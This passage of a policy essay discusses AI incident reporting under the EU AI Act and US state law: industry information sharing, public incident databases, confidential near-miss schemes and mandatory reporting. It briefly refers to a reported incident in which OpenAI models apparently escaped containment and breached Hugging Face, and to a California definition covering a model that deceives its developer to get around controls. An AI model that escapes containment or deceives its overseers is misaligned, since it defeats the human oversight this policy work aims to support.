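In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) counts information as shared between companies only if it goes beyond what they have made public. The companies also promised to set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards. The best-known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have since agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

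Such promises leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 50% for sharing information with other companies and governments, because its framework relied on wording such as "may" and "aim to". The forum's members are also mostly large developers, so a company that makes call-ranking software would gain little from the forum.

Anthropic and Google might have checked their own tests sooner if OpenAI had told them about the wiki incident in the spring. OpenAI may not have known about it then, and nobody outside the companies knows what they told each other. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. But OpenAI's new internal reporting process helps other developers only if the company shares what it learns.

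### Public incident databases

Public databases collect reports of AI failures from the news and, in some cases, from people who submit them. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they are public. Neither is likely to contain the stroke call, because newspapers would not hear about a ranking that a handler corrected in 30 seconds.

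The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that tracks media reports and classifies them automatically. The monitor's entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, shows the limits of this method. Its AI-generated explanation labels the breach a disruption of critical infrastructure, but under the AI Act such a disruption must be serious and irreversible, and nobody has shown that the breach was either. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

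Wei and Heim conclude that public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that industry takes little part in them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. A confidential scheme can hold details that public databases often lack, such as the handler's remark about busy shifts, but it contains only what insiders choose to report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore suggests that governments support independent databases and use them to check what industry reports.

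### Should the law restrict how authorities use reports?

Some proposals would go further than a voluntary scheme can. One would amend the Act to restrict how good-faith reports can be used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that EU aviation law proves a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment of the reporter, and that a similar approach could support Article 73. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. However, the survey only records what physicians said they would do, and a software company might behave differently.

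Lawmakers have already accepted part of this idea, since Article 57(12) rules out fines for companies that make mistakes in good faith in a sandbox. A use restriction would extend similar treatment to products on the market, where mistakes can hurt many more people.

The main objection to a confidential scheme is that it would shield powerful companies. A company with good lawyers could report every embarrassing finding as a near miss to make it unusable as evidence. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. Secrecy would also keep outsiders from helping to investigate incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe how academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies analysed the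 Hugging Face breach in public and raised questions that others had missed. Outsiders also uncovered OpenAI's two incidents from the spring. If the law had let OpenAI treat them as confidential safety information, the AI Office might have been the only body to hear of them.

A narrow rule could meet much of this objection. It would exclude serious incidents, and it would protect an employee's account of a near miss but not the logs, test results or other records, which an authority could still use to prove a breach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a model in which companies receive reduced penalties or immunity only if they find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith.

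Alternatively, the law could protect only individuals. The authority could then fine the software company but could not use the engineer's report against her, and her employer could not discipline her for what she disclosed. The evidence from aviation best supports this option because most of it concerns individuals, and large companies would have little opportunity to use the scheme to avoid penalties. But the company would still have a reason not to pass her report on.

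### A recipient without the power to punish

Another proposal is to send voluntary reports to a body that can't impose fines. Wei and Heim found that people tend to trust such bodies more. A regulator may also be reluctant to hear about incidents that make it look bad. *Beyond Training* adds that when companies, regulators and investigators aren't separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

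The EU has no obvious candidate to run such a scheme. The Act's Scientific Panel has the expertise, but part of its job is to alert the AI Office to risks, so companies might see little difference between reporting to the panel and reporting to the Office. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the panel can raise concerns but cannot independently compel access to information or require anyone to act on its findings. National computer emergency teams already accept near misses under cybersecurity law, but a wrong ranking by software that is running normally isn't a cybersecurity event.

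Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in an agency with little authority, society bears most of the burden of collecting them and gets little of the benefit. They want governments to share the information with those who can act on it, while keeping trade secrets confidential. A neutral recipient would therefore need a duty to warn regulators without saying who reported the problem. This would work for a fault in widely used speech recognition, but less well for the most advanced models, because so few companies make them that the AI Office could often guess which company a warning was about.

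### Should near misses be mandatory?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes extending Article 73 to all types of incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite Georgetown University researchers who would require reporting of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. There are precedents in other fields. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to international aviation rules that require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and to banking rules that treat near-miss data as part of risk management.

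Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should receive some information before harm occurs. If the law requires reports only of deaths and massive damage, they write, governments mostly learn what they would have found out anyway. They also think voluntary reporting penalises candour, because companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. They are writing mainly about American state laws, but OpenAI and Anthropic now face the same problem in Europe.

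The practical objection is the number of reports. Suppose 500 dispatch centres used the software and each reported every ranking that its handlers made more urgent. At 900 a month per centre, authorities would receive 450,000 reports a month, more than the European aviation database received in all of 2019. If the centres reported only strokes and cardiac arrests ranked 3 or 4, the total would be about 6,000 a month.

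The definition is therefore crucial, and a good one is hard to write. California's law on advanced AI developers requires reports of one type of event even if nobody is hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets this definition. They point out that a company often can't tell whether an event meets such conditions without an investigation, which the report is supposed to start.

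A mandate without protection could also make companies look less carefully for errors. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms keep fewer records when they fear others will use them in court. Arnold and Llerena propose allowing companies to submit anonymised and aggregated reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem, and to report periodically instead of after every event. Under such a rule, the dispatch centre would report for April only that 12 strokes and cardiac arrests were ranked too low and corrected in time. The authority would see the pattern without learning which handler took which call, and the handler's remark about busy shifts would stay in the voluntary scheme.

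*The Law of Stop* proposes that deployers report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. This would also limit the misuse of confidential schemes, because a software company could no longer ask the dispatch centre to keep a death within such a scheme while the company decides what to say.
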